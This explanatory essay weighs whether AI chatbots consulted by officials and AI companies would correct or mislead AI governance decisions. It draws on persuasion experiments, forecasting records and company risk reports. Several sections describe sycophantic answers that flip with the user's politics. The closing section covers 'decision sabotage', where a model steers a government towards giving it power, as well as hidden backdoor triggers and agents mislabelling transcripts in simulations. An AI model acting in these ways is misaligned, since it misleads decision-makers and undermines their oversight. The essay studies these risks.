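# Would AI Advisors Correct or Mislead People Who Make AI Governance Decisions?

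## What AI governance decisions are and how chatbots enter them

AI governance is the set of laws, institutions and company practices that shape how people build, release, restrict and oversee artificial intelligence. An AI governance decision is a choice by a government or AI company about these matters, such as whether to release a model, when to classify a model as dangerous, or what a law should require of developers. Decision-makers have always taken advice from staff, scientists, lawyers and lobbyists. They can now also consult language models, which are programs that learn from large amounts of text and then answer questions and write prose, usually through a chat window. A language model is an AI advisor when a person consults it but makes the final decision. Software that decides cases by itself, such as a spam filter, is not an advisor.

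### Two kinds of decision

A company may have to judge whether a model has crossed a danger threshold. Anthropic, the developer of Claude, faced several such judgements in February 2026. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rulebook for catastrophic risks, covers sabotage by AI models, runaway automation of research, known chemical and biological weapons, and novel ones of either kind. For novel weapons, the company had to decide whether Claude Opus 4.6, then its most capable model, could give real help to a well-resourced team trying to make a weapon worse than any past pandemic. In its *Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic judged that the model could not yet do so and put the risk at low, "but with substantial uncertainty". Such judgements affect which safeguards the company uses. Against known weapons, it screens conversations with real-time filters, vets users who want an exemption,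 and guards the model's files against theft, but against novel weapons it listed only continued monitoring of what its models can do, with stronger measures possible later.

Governments write rules. The European Union's AI Act obliges organisations that provide or deploy AI systems to make sure their staff understand the technology well enough. The European Commission, which drafts EU law, then proposed a revision known as the Digital Omnibus. According to Marsh (2026) in *Could AI Chatbots influence a Government’s Decisions?*, the revision could lift the duty from organisations and leave member states and the Commission to promote AI literacy in general. An official drafting such a clause has to estimate what the duty achieves, weigh that against its cost, and write the clause so that a court can apply it. National ministries do the same work, and it can fail at the drafting stage, as with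 the AI policy that South Africa withdrew.

What counts as a mistake differs between the two cases. Whether a model can help someone build a weapon is a factual question, however hard it is to test, and better tests may later show that the company was wrong. The literacy clause rests partly on facts and partly on a choice between aims, so two well-informed officials can disagree about it without either being wrong. An advisor can correct a mistaken estimate but may have nothing to correct when officials differ only in what they value.

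### Risk reports and who approves them

A risk report is an AI company's written assessment of the dangers its models pose, used to support decisions about release and safeguards. Anthropic's February 2026 report was the first under the third version of its policy, and the company expects to publish a new one every three to six months. A risk report goes further than a system card, the technical account published with each new model, because it covers all of the company's models, including those that only staff can use, and assesses safeguards as well as capabilities. For each danger, Anthropic discusses both the risk that its models add to what other developers' models already pose and the risk the world would face if every developer had similar models and practices. The evidence for such judgements ranges from automated tests to a survey of the company's staff. In the February report's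 summary, Anthropic concludes that its continued development of AI passes "a societal cost-benefit test", a conclusion on which its business depends.

Executives generally make the final decision. Under the second version of Anthropic's policy, this fell to the chief executive and a designated Responsible Scaling Officer. At OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, the Preparedness Framework of April 2025 has staff write one report on a model's capabilities and another on its safeguards. An internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the reports and makes a recommendation, the company's leadership decides, and a board committee oversees the process. Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, follows a Frontier Safety Framework. Under its early 2025 version, internal councils on safety and responsibility were to approve the company's response when a model neared a dangerous level of capability. A language model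 could be used at any of these stages, for example to summarise test results for the reviewers or to draft the recommendation.

Few people outside an AI company can check the reasoning behind its decisions. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, assessed how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR reported that it could share its broadest conclusions freely, but that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. It also reported that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organizations were unsure what to make of it. Advice probably matters more in such cases than when a single test settles the question, because someone has to turn ambiguous results into a yes-or-no decision.

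### What officials use chatbots for

In practice, an AI advisor summarises documents, drafts text, forecasts events, criticises plans and rates evidence. A person still makes the decision, but the advisor changes the information that person sees. For example, a minister who reads only a summary of a consultation does not see what the summary omits.

The British government's Redbox was a tool for the first of these tasks. DSIT's *Redbox*, an official record from the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, says the tool existed because the Cabinet Office had banned ChatGPT and civil servants had no language model they could use with sensitive documents. It also credits the tool with "aiding in decision-making and policy development". DBT's *Redbox*, a second record from the Department for Business and Trade, lists summarising, finding information, comparing texts and generating insights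 as work that staff had previously done by hand. According to Marsh, Redbox had more than 6,000 users sending 30,000 messages a week by the summer of 2025. By October the government was winding it down.

There are two published explanations for the closure of Redbox. Marsh quotes one that attributes it to commercial products, above all Microsoft's Copilot Chat, which many departments could by then use for free. Global Government Forum's *UK closes AI pilots amid ‘strategic changes’ to prioritise legacy tech overhaul* reports a letter in which the technology department said it was ending Redbox and several other pilots to shift effort towards ageing government computer systems. Departments kept using chatbots. The Cabinet Office moved to Google's Gemini, and the Ministry of Justice arranged ChatGPT access for 2,500 civil servants. *From Redbox to DBT Assist* (Dennen and Chernbumroong, 2026)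 reports that the trade department kept its own version of Redbox, whose code had become very different from the original, and renamed it DBT Assist.

Switzerland's GovGPT is less transparent. Marsh, who leads technology research at the campaign group AlgorithmWatch, found that it runs on Meta's openly available LLaMA model. Marsh also found repeated mentions of it in Swiss newspapers but none on official government websites.

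Karsten Wildberger, Germany's digital minister, told the newspaper *Die Zeit* that he often spends one to two hours a day with chatbots, Claude in particular, to structure his thoughts. He dictates loose ideas, asks the chatbot to order them and add two or three more, reflects, and repeats the process, usually four or five times. AlgorithmWatch then filed a freedom-of-information request for the prompts he had written in his official capacity. His ministry replied that he had not used AI chatbots in his function as minister. Both accounts can be true only if thinking about his field is not part of a minister's job, which Marsh reasonably doubts. Official registers are also of limited use for tracking this kind of use, because they record the tools a government buys or builds and miss a minister's conversations with a commercial chatbot.

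DSIT's *Plain text copy of Peter Kyle's ChatGPT history* (2025) reproduces seven questions Kyle asked while he was Britain's technology secretary, along with the answers. Most are harmless, such as which podcasts he should appear on, what digital inclusion means (asked twice), and how to explain antimatter and quantum physics. In the one question that touches on AI policy, Kyle asked why small and medium-sized British businesses were slow to adopt AI. The reply gave ten reasons, including data-protection rules and a lack of government support. It also proposed remedies he had not asked for, including government grants, awareness campaigns and training programmes, and it cited no sources. Nothing indicates that Kyle acted on the reply, but it shows that a chatbot asked to explain a problem may also recommend policies.

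Later requests produced less. In one reply, DSIT said that its other ministers had not used ChatGPT in an official capacity. In April 2025, DSIT (2025) confirmed that it held information relevant to a wider request, but withheld it. That request named four ministers and covered "other generative AI systems" besides ChatGPT. Both replies can be true if those ministers used other products. According to Marsh, the government rejected further requests for prompts as "vexatious". Marsh found no comparable release in Germany or Switzerland.

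The cases from 2026 involve higher offices. Friedrich Merz, the German chancellor, said in a speech that he had tried an AI tool on a pension bill and found its suggestions astonishing, "even down to specific wording". In November an aide to Andy Burnham, the British prime minister, asked ChatGPT for comments on a draft speech. Downing Street says none of the suggestions went into the text, according to EconoTimes' *Downing Street Says Aide Sought ChatGPT Feedback on Speech Draft*.

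In the most serious case, according to press reports, Donald Trump spent hours with Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's AI company, during a meeting in December 2025 and asked how Venezuelans would respond to the capture of their president, Nicolás Maduro. Grok answered that many would probably celebrate. A few weeks later Trump ordered the capture. In a letter of 28 October 2026, House Judiciary Democrats (2026) asked whether the reports were true and told the White House that the law required it to preserve any such exchanges. No evidence shows that Grok's answer decided the matter, as The Korea Times' *Does White House ask AI to decide policy?* (2026) points out, and the letter comes from the president's political opponents. The letter also describes how the US military was preparing to intercept a Chinese ship over an intelligence report about nuclear components when officials discovered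 that the report relied on a chatbot that had misidentified the cargo.

Governments disagree about how much of this to allow. Hosford (2026) reported in August, in *Government departments deny using AI to answer questions from TDs* (members of the Irish parliament), that Irish departments let civil servants use certain AI tools but forbid them to generate answers with AI. Britain's AI minister, by contrast, ordered changes to guidance that had urged civil servants to limit their use of AI, according to *AI minister updates guidance after 'don’t thank ChatGPT' advice to civil servants* (Koopman, 2026). The choice of method also matters. Aleksei Turobov and Diane Coyle, two researchers at Cambridge, tested four ways of analysing documents with language models on 63 United Nations texts. They found no technical criterion for preferring one of the four, so officials must weigh speed, cost, depth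 and oversight themselves, as *AI archetypes for policy analysis* (Leam, 2026) explains.

Almost none of these episodes is an AI governance decision. Kyle's question about AI adoption and Wildberger's daily sessions come closest, but the public record doesn't link a chatbot's answer to a later decision by either minister.

### What companies use them for

AI companies have used their models to rate evidence that bears directly on governance. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (September 2026) proposed that developers publish how much of their research AI performs, how well they oversee the actions of AI agents (models that carry out tasks on their own), and how they divide their computing power. To estimate the first, Anthropic had its own models rate the work on a scale from the research group Epoch AI. By these ratings, Claude "led"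 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development in August, up from about 1 per cent early in the year. Soni's Reuters report, *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* (2026), adds that AI collaborated with people on more than 90 per cent of the work and ran no part of it fully autonomously.

Human raters could hardly have kept up with the roughly 30,000 agents at work on Anthropic's main internal platform at any one time, so using AI raters is practical. But the raters belong to the same model family as the system they are measuring. If Claude models tend to give AI more or less credit for a task than a human reviewer would, the whole figure shifts in that direction, and rating more tasks does not correct the bias. Anthropic offers the numbers to governments and the public while they are considering whether to slow AI development, so a skewed rating could influence a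 decision about the industry.

In its February *Risk Report*, Anthropic defines sabotage to include a model manipulating an organisation's decision-making. One of the pathways it examines is sabotage of decisions within major governments. The company acknowledges that mistakes in high-stakes settings, as well as hostile aims, could cause such damage. It rated the overall risk of sabotage "very low but not negligible".

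### Terms

A bias is a systematic error, which pushes judgements in the same direction in case after case. Suppose a safety team puts the chance of failure at 10 per cent for each of many product launches, and 20 per cent of them fail. Its estimates have a bias of ten percentage points towards optimism. Averaging several independent opinions reduces random error, which is scatter around the truth, but not a bias that all of them share. Debiasing means reducing bias.

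Inherited bias is a systematic error that a model acquires from its training data, training feedback or developer's choices. Sycophancy is a model's tendency to fit its answer to what the user seems to believe or want. Marsh and a colleague produced an example of sycophancy on AI regulation. They had a model answer two emails asking what the evidence most strongly supported. One was written in the name of a centre-left German politician who favoured strong rules, and the other in the name of Merz, the centre-right leader, with concerns about the burden on firms. The model's first reply was that the evidence favoured strong regulation, and its second was that the evidence favoured caution, each with "medium confidence". The test was small, and other similar prompts did not flip the answer.

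Overreliance is following advice when it is wrong, and underreliance is rejecting advice when it is right. Both may have occurred when the Trump administration set the tariffs it announced in April 2025. Observers worked out a formula that would produce the strange figures and noticed that several chatbots gave the same formula when asked how to fix trade deficits. The chatbots' answers included warnings that the formula was crude and risky. Marsh concedes that nobody can prove officials took the formula from a chatbot, but if they did, they followed the bad part of the advice and ignored the warnings.

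### The question and three views

One view is that AI advisors would correct errors of judgement by the people who make AI governance decisions, because the advisors have wider knowledge and make steadier estimates. Another is that they would mislead users by adding inherited biases and agreeing with whatever users already think. A third is that the result depends less on the models than on when officials and executives ask for advice, how much weight they give it and whether they check it.

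## The case that AI advisors would correct human errors

The optimistic view depends on three claims: people who make decisions about AI commit large, avoidable errors; a good advisor would point out many of these errors in time; and people would act on the advice once they knew the advisor's record. If any of these claims is false, advisors would correct few errors.

"Humans often make big mistakes," writes Qureshi (2025) in *Using AI to enhance societal decision making*, an article for the careers charity 80,000 Hours. Her examples are governments that ignored climate scientists for decades, responded poorly to early warnings about COVID-19, and entered wars that every side came to regret. She argues that people sometimes misread the facts and sometimes see a problem but fail to act on it together. AI could make both failures more harmful, she says, by forcing people to make decisions in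 months that once took years. She proposes AI fact-checkers and forecasting systems to address the first failure, and tools for negotiating and verifying agreements to address the second. She expects such tools to do more good than harm because she thinks most harmful decisions come from misunderstanding or poor coordination, and few from malice. However, she calls the field immature and warns that some projects could backfire. She would like to see perhaps a few hundred more people working in it.

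The researcher Lukas Finnveden thinks that most of the risk of AI systems seizing power comes from "unforced errors". Almost nobody in power wants this to happen, but he thinks many of them underestimate the danger. He says that if people held well-calibrated beliefs about the risk, his own estimate of its probability would fall by more than half. In Forethought's *Project ideas* (2024), he had already argued that excellent and trusted advice about the risk would reduce it significantly. These are one person's judgements, and he offers no measurement of what officials or executives believe. Someone who thinks officials exaggerate the danger could accept the same argument and expect good advice to make them less worried.

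### Shulman's pandemic example

Carl Shulman, a researcher who studies the effects of advanced AI, made this case in much more detail in a 2024 interview with 80,000 Hours. He went through the COVID-19 pandemic stage by stage and described what trusted AI advisors would have changed.

Before COVID-19, experts knew that pandemics recur and that a coronavirus was a likely cause of the next one. Shulman puts the damage from COVID-19 at more than $10 trillion. If such a pandemic had a 1% chance of happening each year, the expected loss would be $100 billion a year, so very large spending on prevention would pay for itself. When the first patients appeared in Wuhan, local officials had reason to play down news that could hurt their careers. In Shulman's account, an AI advisor could have told them what served the country as a whole, and they could have cited its advice to protect themselves. In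 the United States, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention botched its own test and blocked all others. An advisor could have shown the president how much harm the delay would do and urged him to overrule the agency. Shulman also thinks that the American vaccine programme, Operation Warp Speed, deserved at least ten times more money, and that European governments lost $10 or $100 for every dollar they saved by haggling over vaccine prices.

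Ignorance explains only some of these failures. A politician who pays for an unproven vaccine may look foolish if it fails and gets less credit if it works, so delay can be politically safer even when people die as a result. Shulman proposes a public advisor, which he calls "HonestGPT", whose estimates everyone can see. Ministers could then point to its advice if things went wrong, but would lose that excuse if they had rejected it. The advisor would therefore improve decisions partly by changing whom the public blames.

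Rob Wiblin, who interviewed Shulman, objected that some social questions may be unanswerable without experiments that nobody can run, that many people distrust even sources with excellent records, and that an opposition party might ask its own advisor how to slow the vaccine down. Shulman replied that some people already forecast such questions better than others, so there is a skill to improve. He said leaders would not have to persuade the public first, because each could use a system that their own allies had built or checked. He also argued that sabotage works only while voters blame the wrong party, and he thinks even 5 per cent of voters could change this if they took honest assessments seriously. This last reply partly assumes what it needs to show, because those voters would already have to trust the advisor.

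Shulman also knows in hindsight that the vaccines worked, whereas an advisor in early 2020 would have had to recommend the spending without knowing that they would. He points out that people who understood the technology believed at the time that vaccines could arrive much faster than before. But the advisor he describes is a future system with superhuman judgement that rival parties have verified. In the same interview, he said that language models were not yet very good at forecasting.

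### A survey of sixteen staff

Anthropic's February 2026 risk report documents an avoidable error in a decision about AI. Anthropic had to judge whether Claude Opus 4.6 could automate research and development, which might speed up technology enough to upset the balance of power between countries. Its automated tests no longer settled the question. The model came close to the maximum score on most items in one internal set of research tasks. It scored 0.613 on another, where a score below 0.6 would have ruled out that it matched an entry-level researcher. Anthropic therefore relied heavily on a survey of 16 technical staff about whether the model, with better tools built around it, could replace an entry-level researcher within three months. It reported that none of them thought this more likely than not, and it rated the risk of catastrophe very low.

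METR examined this argument in its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026). The lowest answer staff could choose was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". Someone who put the chance at 1 per cent would have given the same answer as someone who put it at 45 per cent, so even sixteen such answers could not show that the chance was very low.

The wording also suggested the expected result. Staff read at the top that the survey was a main input for "ruling out or in" a higher tier of danger, and the heading above the key question mentioned capabilities "that we don't expect to see" in the next three months. Five of the sixteen still gave answers that implied a higher risk. Anthropic then messaged those five directly to ask what they meant. It concluded that they had been thinking of a different or easier threshold, or had become more pessimistic about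 the model on reflection, although one of them never directly answered the question. People may feel more pressure to give a reassuring answer in a conversation than in a survey. Anthropic also followed up only on the worrying answers, so any of the other eleven who gave a reassuring answer because they misread the question had no chance to revise it.

METR treated the follow-ups, the wording and the small sample as minor issues, and it saw no sign that Anthropic had strongly pressured the five respondents. It gave more weight to the missing low-probability answers and to its own earlier research, which made it doubt that people can judge how much AI affects their work. It also objected that full automation is too strict a threshold, because progress could still accelerate dangerously if AI ran every experiment and people only chose the direction of research.

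METR still agreed that the risk was very low, based on its own tests of the model and on months of public use without a credible report of Opus 4.6 automating a dangerous field of research. METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed based on Anthropic's evidence alone. Anthropic's argument was weak, and a company that reasons this way about a more capable model could reach a wrong answer.

These are ordinary faults of survey design, and METR recommends simple remedies: ask more people, use neutral wording, and offer an answer such as "under 1 per cent" or let staff enter any percentage. A language model asked to criticise the questionnaire might well have suggested the same changes before anyone filled it in, whereas METR began its official review in March and delivered its final versions at the end of April. But human reviewers found the faults, even though the company's staff already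 used Claude heavily. Nothing published shows whether anyone asked Claude to check the survey and, if so, whether it missed the problems or staff ignored its suggestions.

### Forecasts that were too slow

The survey shows a single team making mistakes. Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, looked for errors shared by whole groups. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026), he compared 18 months of forecasts, including his own, with what happened.

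| What people forecast | Who forecast it | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a test of hard mathematics | Todd | 32% by the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | Todd | 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of task that AI completes 80% of the time, in human working hours | Most forecasters | 3 hours by the end of 2026 | Reached in April 2026 |
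| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters | $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| AI solves a famous open problem in mathematics | Over 1,000 AI researchers (median) | About 2054 | September 2026 |

Todd was more optimistic about both tests than most forecasters, but his forecasts were still far too low. The general public underestimated progress the most, along with superforecasters, who have an excellent record of predicting geopolitical events. AI experts underestimated it less, and the heads of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. Todd reckons that reading a company leader's "six months" as six to 18 months would have worked well.

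Forecasts that were too low on so many questions suggest a bias, but the errors are not independent evidence of one. Test scores, task lengths and revenue all rose with the same surge in AI capability, so anyone who misjudged the surge would have been wrong about all of them. Some forecasts were also too high. *AI 2027*, a scenario published in 2025, described an especially fast rise of AI. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, two of its authors, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), found that progress was running at about 65 per cent of the pace they had predicted, and they later revised that figure to about 75 per cent. Most forecasters were also right that AI would not yet have large effects on economic output or employment, so the bias was more about AI's capabilities than its economic effects.

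Forecasts matter for governance because a threshold or deadline in a law usually depends on one. A government that expects models to stay below some level for five years may put off preparing for models that exceed it. Anthropic also asked its survey respondents for a forecast, looking three months ahead.

Todd gives two reasons for his forecasting errors. In early 2025 nobody could be sure whether a recent speed-up would last, so he often placed his forecasts halfway between the old trend and the new one. An AI advisor would have faced the same uncertainty. He also failed to appreciate how scores rise on a logarithmic curve, where going from 2 to 4 per cent is as big a step as going from 10 to 20 per cent. A chatbot could have quickly explained this if he had thought to ask. Todd says that he had corrected both mistakes by the end of 2025 and that his forecasts then improved. Whether a model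 would have made better forecasts itself is a separate question.

### Whether a chatbot can change a mistaken mind

Finnveden's suggestions for an advisor are more modest than Shulman's, and current chatbots could attempt most of them. People's estimates tend to stay close to the first number they see, so the advisor could offer a second number from the other end of the range. People also judge how common something is by the examples that come to mind, so the advisor could supply representative examples. If someone opposes a change merely because it is a change, the advisor could ask whether they would welcome a change in the opposite direction. It could also search a person's stated views for contradictions. Finnveden says researchers should test whether such methods help people answer difficult questions.

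The best-known experiments on correcting false beliefs with a chatbot concern conspiracy theories, which psychologists had long thought very hard to dispel. Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024), in *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, had believers describe a theory and their evidence for it. OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo then answered that evidence in conversation, while a comparison group talked to it about something unrelated. Belief in the theory fell by about 20 per cent, and the effect was still present two months later, even among people with deeply entrenched beliefs. In September 2026 the team corrected its dataset, *Data from: Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, and the reduction remained about 20 per cent, with 2,044 believers in the main analyses. A professional fact-checker rated 99.2 per cent of the chatbot's claims true and the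 rest misleading, according to Scimex's *EXPERT REACTION*, a science news briefing.

In *Short Dialogues with AI Reduce Belief in Antisemitic Conspiracy Theories*, Rabb, Levontin and colleagues, a team that overlaps with the original one, obtained a similar result with prejudice against Jews. The original researchers, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026), then tried to find out why the method works. Their paper, *Just the Facts*, describes two new experiments with 2,193 American adults in which they removed possible causes one at a time. They told some participants in advance that the AI would try to change their minds. For others, they presented the conversation as a debate, roughly halved the length of the AI's replies, or told the AI to inform without trying to persuade. In the second experiment, which used the newer GPT-5.2, some participants received a single tailored message instead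 of a conversation. The effect persisted after each of these changes. It shrank substantially only when the researchers told the model to persuade without facts or reasoning.

The team also checked whether the effect came from how it measured belief. In the original design, participants explained their evidence before they first rated the theory, and the statement they rated often included that evidence. A lower rating afterwards might have meant only that they had given up one piece of evidence. The effect held when participants rated their belief before explaining their evidence, and also when the statement left the evidence out.

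If the facts themselves persuade people, an AI advisor needs neither charm nor a long conversation, and a well-argued memo to an official might be enough. Costello and colleagues suggest that people might be equally effective if they could supply comparable evidence. The AI's advantage would then be that it has relevant facts available on almost any subject.

But the experiments dealt with theories that a large body of published evidence contradicts. Historians have documented the moon landings in detail, for example. When an executive has to decide whether a new model could speed up weapons research, much of the evidence is new, secret or open to several interpretations, and a chatbot cannot supply facts that nobody has established. The experiments also measured belief among volunteers recruited online, and changing a private belief is easier than changing a decision that an organisation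 has invested in.

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), a much larger study, raises a more serious problem. The researchers had 76,977 British adults discuss political issues with one of 19 language models, each told to argue for a position chosen in advance, and then checked 466,769 of the models' factual claims. Here too, facts and evidence persuaded people. Telling a model to focus on information raised its effect from 8.3 to 10.6 percentage points on a scale of agreement, more than appeals to morality or storytelling did. Tailoring the argument to the individual added less than one point.

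Telling the most persuasive models to concentrate on information made them less accurate. When a March 2025 version of OpenAI's GPT-4o was given this instruction, 62 per cent of its claims were accurate, compared with 78 per cent under other instructions. In the conditions that the researchers estimated to be the most persuasive, the models made about 22 checkable claims per conversation, and nearly 30 per cent of these were inaccurate, compared with an average of 16 per cent across all conditions.

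Models seemed to persuade people through the number of claims they made rather than through false claims. When Hackenburg and colleagues told one model to make facts up, its accuracy fell but it became no more convincing. A model pushed to produce many claims made more mistakes, and participants still moved towards its position. At least a third of GPT-4o's persuasive effect remained a month later.

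Together, the two sets of experiments support the claim that chatbots can correct a mistaken belief, but only if the chatbot is right. A stream of relevant claims changes minds whether the claims support a true conclusion or one that somebody has assigned to the model. In the conspiracy experiments, the researchers had the model argue for what the evidence supported. An official who asks an open question has no guarantee that the model will do the same, although a model that nobody has told to persuade may well be more careful than those in the British study. The models also date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may make fewer errors. Greater size alone did not prevent errors, since GPT-4.5, one of the largest models in the study, was less accurate than the much older GPT-3.5.

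### Whether people would act on the advice

Shulman and Finnveden expect trust to come from a track record that anyone can check. A developer can withhold all information about events after a certain date from a model and then score its predictions of those events, which is hard to do with a person. Finnveden wants organisations to start building such records now, because reputations take years to earn. He also thinks people will commit to a method more readily before they know which side of a dispute it will favour. Shulman imagines political rivals who each train a model to predict accurately, inspect how it works, and get the same answers. He compares this with scientists of different religions who all accept that dinosaurs lived millions of years ago. A voter with no technical knowledge could rely on the rivals' agreement.

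A track record is easiest to build on questions that resolve quickly and often, such as what next month's inflation figure will be. Decisions about dangerous AI rarely provide such feedback. If a company releases a model and no catastrophe follows, the risk may have been negligible or the company may have been lucky. Finnveden and Shulman therefore propose finding out which ways of reasoning work on questions with known answers and applying them to the rest. Todd's results show a risk in this step. Superforecasters, who had earned their reputation by predicting geopolitical events, predicted AI progress less accurately than AI experts did. An official who trusted them because of their record would have planned for slower progress than occurred.

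Models that have learned from much the same text could also make the same mistake, in which case their agreement is weaker evidence than Shulman's comparison suggests. People do not always want accuracy, either. Shulman concedes that audiences often prefer news that supports their own side, and that some people may ask an AI to protect their beliefs from challenge. His best guess is still that AI will greatly improve public understanding, though he thinks the overall result will be either much better or much worse than today.

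The advice also has to arrive in time. Finnveden says it is unclear whether AI will become good at analysing the dangers of advanced AI before or after it gains the capabilities that create them. Qureshi similarly worries about leaving the work to the market, because companies have good reason to build forecasting tools for financial trading but much less reason to build them for public policy.

Advice is hardest to trust when it concerns the company that made the advisor. Shulman gives the example of an official who asks ChatGPT how to regulate OpenAI and receives a proposal that favours OpenAI. The proposal might be correct, but the official would need a way to check it without relying on OpenAI's word.

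## The case that AI advisors would mislead the people they advise

Chatbots persuade people with relevant facts, whichever conclusion the facts support, so an official who consults one needs some reason to think its answers lean towards the truth. There are three reasons to doubt that they do: a model may repeat errors from its training, tell users what they want to hear, or serve an interest other than the user's. In each case, the answer could mislead the official even if every sentence in it passed a fact-check.

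### Errors from training

Training can mislead an official only if the text a model learns from contains a systematic error, later training leaves that error in place, and the official doesn't already know better. Forecasts of AI progress may well meet all three conditions. Models learn from forecasts like those Todd found to be too low. A model advising a ministry in 2025 could have correctly reported that the median AI researcher surveyed did not expect AI to solve a famous open problem in mathematics until about 2054. An official who checked would have found the survey and become more confident in a date nearly 30 years too late.

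Some errors affect how a model weighs evidence. Marsh and his colleague asked models to rate an argument for nuclear power and changed only the organisation credited with it. In one case, a model rated the argument 0.78 out of 1 when it was credited to a university economics institute, but 0.58 when it was credited to a foundation that opposes nuclear power, because the model judged it implausible that the foundation would argue this. Many people would instead give extra weight to an argument that goes against its author's usual position. A model summarising evidence on an AI bill might similarly discount an AI company's call for strict rules as out of character, without stating anything false.

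### Agreement with the user

Sycophancy misleads people when the model has hints about what they hope to hear, its training has rewarded agreeable answers, and they mistake its agreement for independent support. Officials often supply these hints. Marsh found that guidance and training courses for civil servants advise them to add context to their prompts, such as the name of the minister they are briefing. His two emails about AI regulation contained such hints, and the model's verdict matched the hints in each, even though both emails asked for an evidence-based answer that acknowledged uncertainty.

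Checking either reply for errors would not have revealed that the verdict depended on the recipient. Both replies could cite sound evidence, one that weak rules entrench large firms and the other that compliance costs hurt small ones. Someone would have to compare the two replies to see the problem, and an official normally sees only one.

In *Wise AI Advisors at the Hinge of History*, Ben Goldhaber fears that AI advisors might entrench people's existing beliefs with convincing but unwise arguments. He is otherwise hopeful. He thinks advisors with reliable, shared methods of reasoning could help governments and the public agree to avoid an uncontrolled race in which AI systems build ever more capable successors, if it really is dangerous. But he assumes that developers will have largely solved sycophancy first.

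### Whose interest the advice serves

When an official asks a chatbot how to regulate its developer, as in Shulman's example, the developer has a conflict of interest. Goldhaber lists this conflict among the dangers of AI advisors, because many developers have a strong incentive for "subtly pushing against catastrophic risk concerns". He also warns of "truth-washing", in which many groups claim to offer truthful AI and users cannot tell which claims to believe. Even experts may find it too hard to verify that a policy recommendation is wise. Trustworthy advisors may take longer to build than merely capable ones, and people who rely on AI advisors could gradually lose control of decisions. Goldhaber insists that nobody should build an advisor to promote a particular policy, because it would lose the trust that makes it useful.

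This conflict can distort advice only if the developer's interest differs from the user's, that interest affects the answers, and the resulting slant is too small for the user to notice. The developer's interest is easy to document. Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Warns Government Attitudes May Hurt Customer Ties, IPO Prospectus Shows* (2026) reports that Anthropic warned in its prospectus that government attitudes could hurt its relations with customers. Companies routinely include such warnings, but this one does confirm that policy affects Anthropic's income.

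It is harder to tell which policies an AI company's interest would favor. Anthropic argues that AI companies should not be the only ones deciding whether their systems are safe. Its legislative proposals would require safety frameworks, system cards, prompt reports of critical incidents, and a risk report at least every six months. Anthropic already publishes frameworks, system cards and risk reports, so complying would probably cost it less than it would cost a rival that does not. If Claude recommended the same law, the advice could be good for the public, good for Anthropic, or both. An official could not correct for the slant by assuming that every AI company wants weak rules.

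A developer's interest can also shape a model without anyone intending it to. Staff decide which answers to reward in training, and many probably share their employer's view of AI. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic said that in automated tests its models tend to be more positive about the company and its leaders than about other leading developers. It called this evidence anecdotal and said the preference did not amount to a tendency to sabotage rivals. But a model with no such tendency could still describe one company's safety record a little more warmly than another's.

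There is also some evidence that AI models do not always side with their developers. Anthropic's August 2026 risk report includes Claude's review of the company's assessment of the risk from its models. According to the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz in *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), the review raised a concern about safety tests, which Anthropic had largely dismissed, that developers who know what a test measures may end up training models to do well on it. A good score would then be weaker evidence of safety than it appears. Claude can therefore criticise Anthropic when asked, at least in a document that Anthropic chose to publish. The review does not show how Claude would answer an official who asked a general question about AI law without asking for criticism of Anthropic.

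### Sabotage of government decisions

Bad advice could also serve the interests of the model itself, or of someone who had tampered with it. In its February report, Anthropic calls one form of this "decision sabotage". In this scenario, a model that strongly influences which information and ideas reach important decision-makers uses that influence to steer a government towards giving it more power or serving another of its aims. Anthropic believes that governments account for most of the risk that remains outside AI developers.

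Such a model would have to make many inconspicuous choices about what to show ministers and their staff. Anthropic gave three reasons for rating the risk low:

- **No consistent aim.** The company found no sign that Claude Opus 4.6 has goals that would lead it to attempt this. It considers this largely sufficient, because sabotage would require the same aim to appear in many conversations.
- **Cautious governments.** Governments adopt new technology slowly, and AI models do not yet have a public reputation for high reliability, so officials are unlikely to let one shape their views very much.
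- **A chance of detection.** Users might notice suspicious reasoning or inexplicable recommendations. Anthropic called this a weak safeguard, because it can monitor customers' use far less closely than its own.

The first reason matters most, but there is little evidence for it in government work. The company cites only "a few very lightweight assessments" of whether its models would behave differently when managing information for a government. It had seen no successful case of an adversary planting a hidden trigger for bad behaviour, but it could not fully rule one out, partly because it knows too little about how governments use its models to test them realistically. In simulations by Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, models working as autonomous agents mislabelled transcripts to influence later outcomes. This shows that such behaviour can occur in an experiment, but not how often it would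 occur in a ministry.

Anthropic also listed developments that would cast doubt on its assessment, including credible evidence that a major government where Claude is in use relies so heavily on any language model that the model could strongly influence high-stakes decisions. Trump's reported conversations with Grok show how difficult this condition is to monitor, because the public learned of them through the press. The conversations would not meet the condition by themselves, since one leader's use is not heavy reliance by a government.

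This condition also conflicts with the optimistic view. Shulman and Finnveden want advisors to earn a reputation for accuracy so that leaders will rely on them, but Anthropic counts the lack of such a reputation as a protection. If advisors earned one, that protection would weaken, and safety would depend much more on knowing that the models had no harmful aims.

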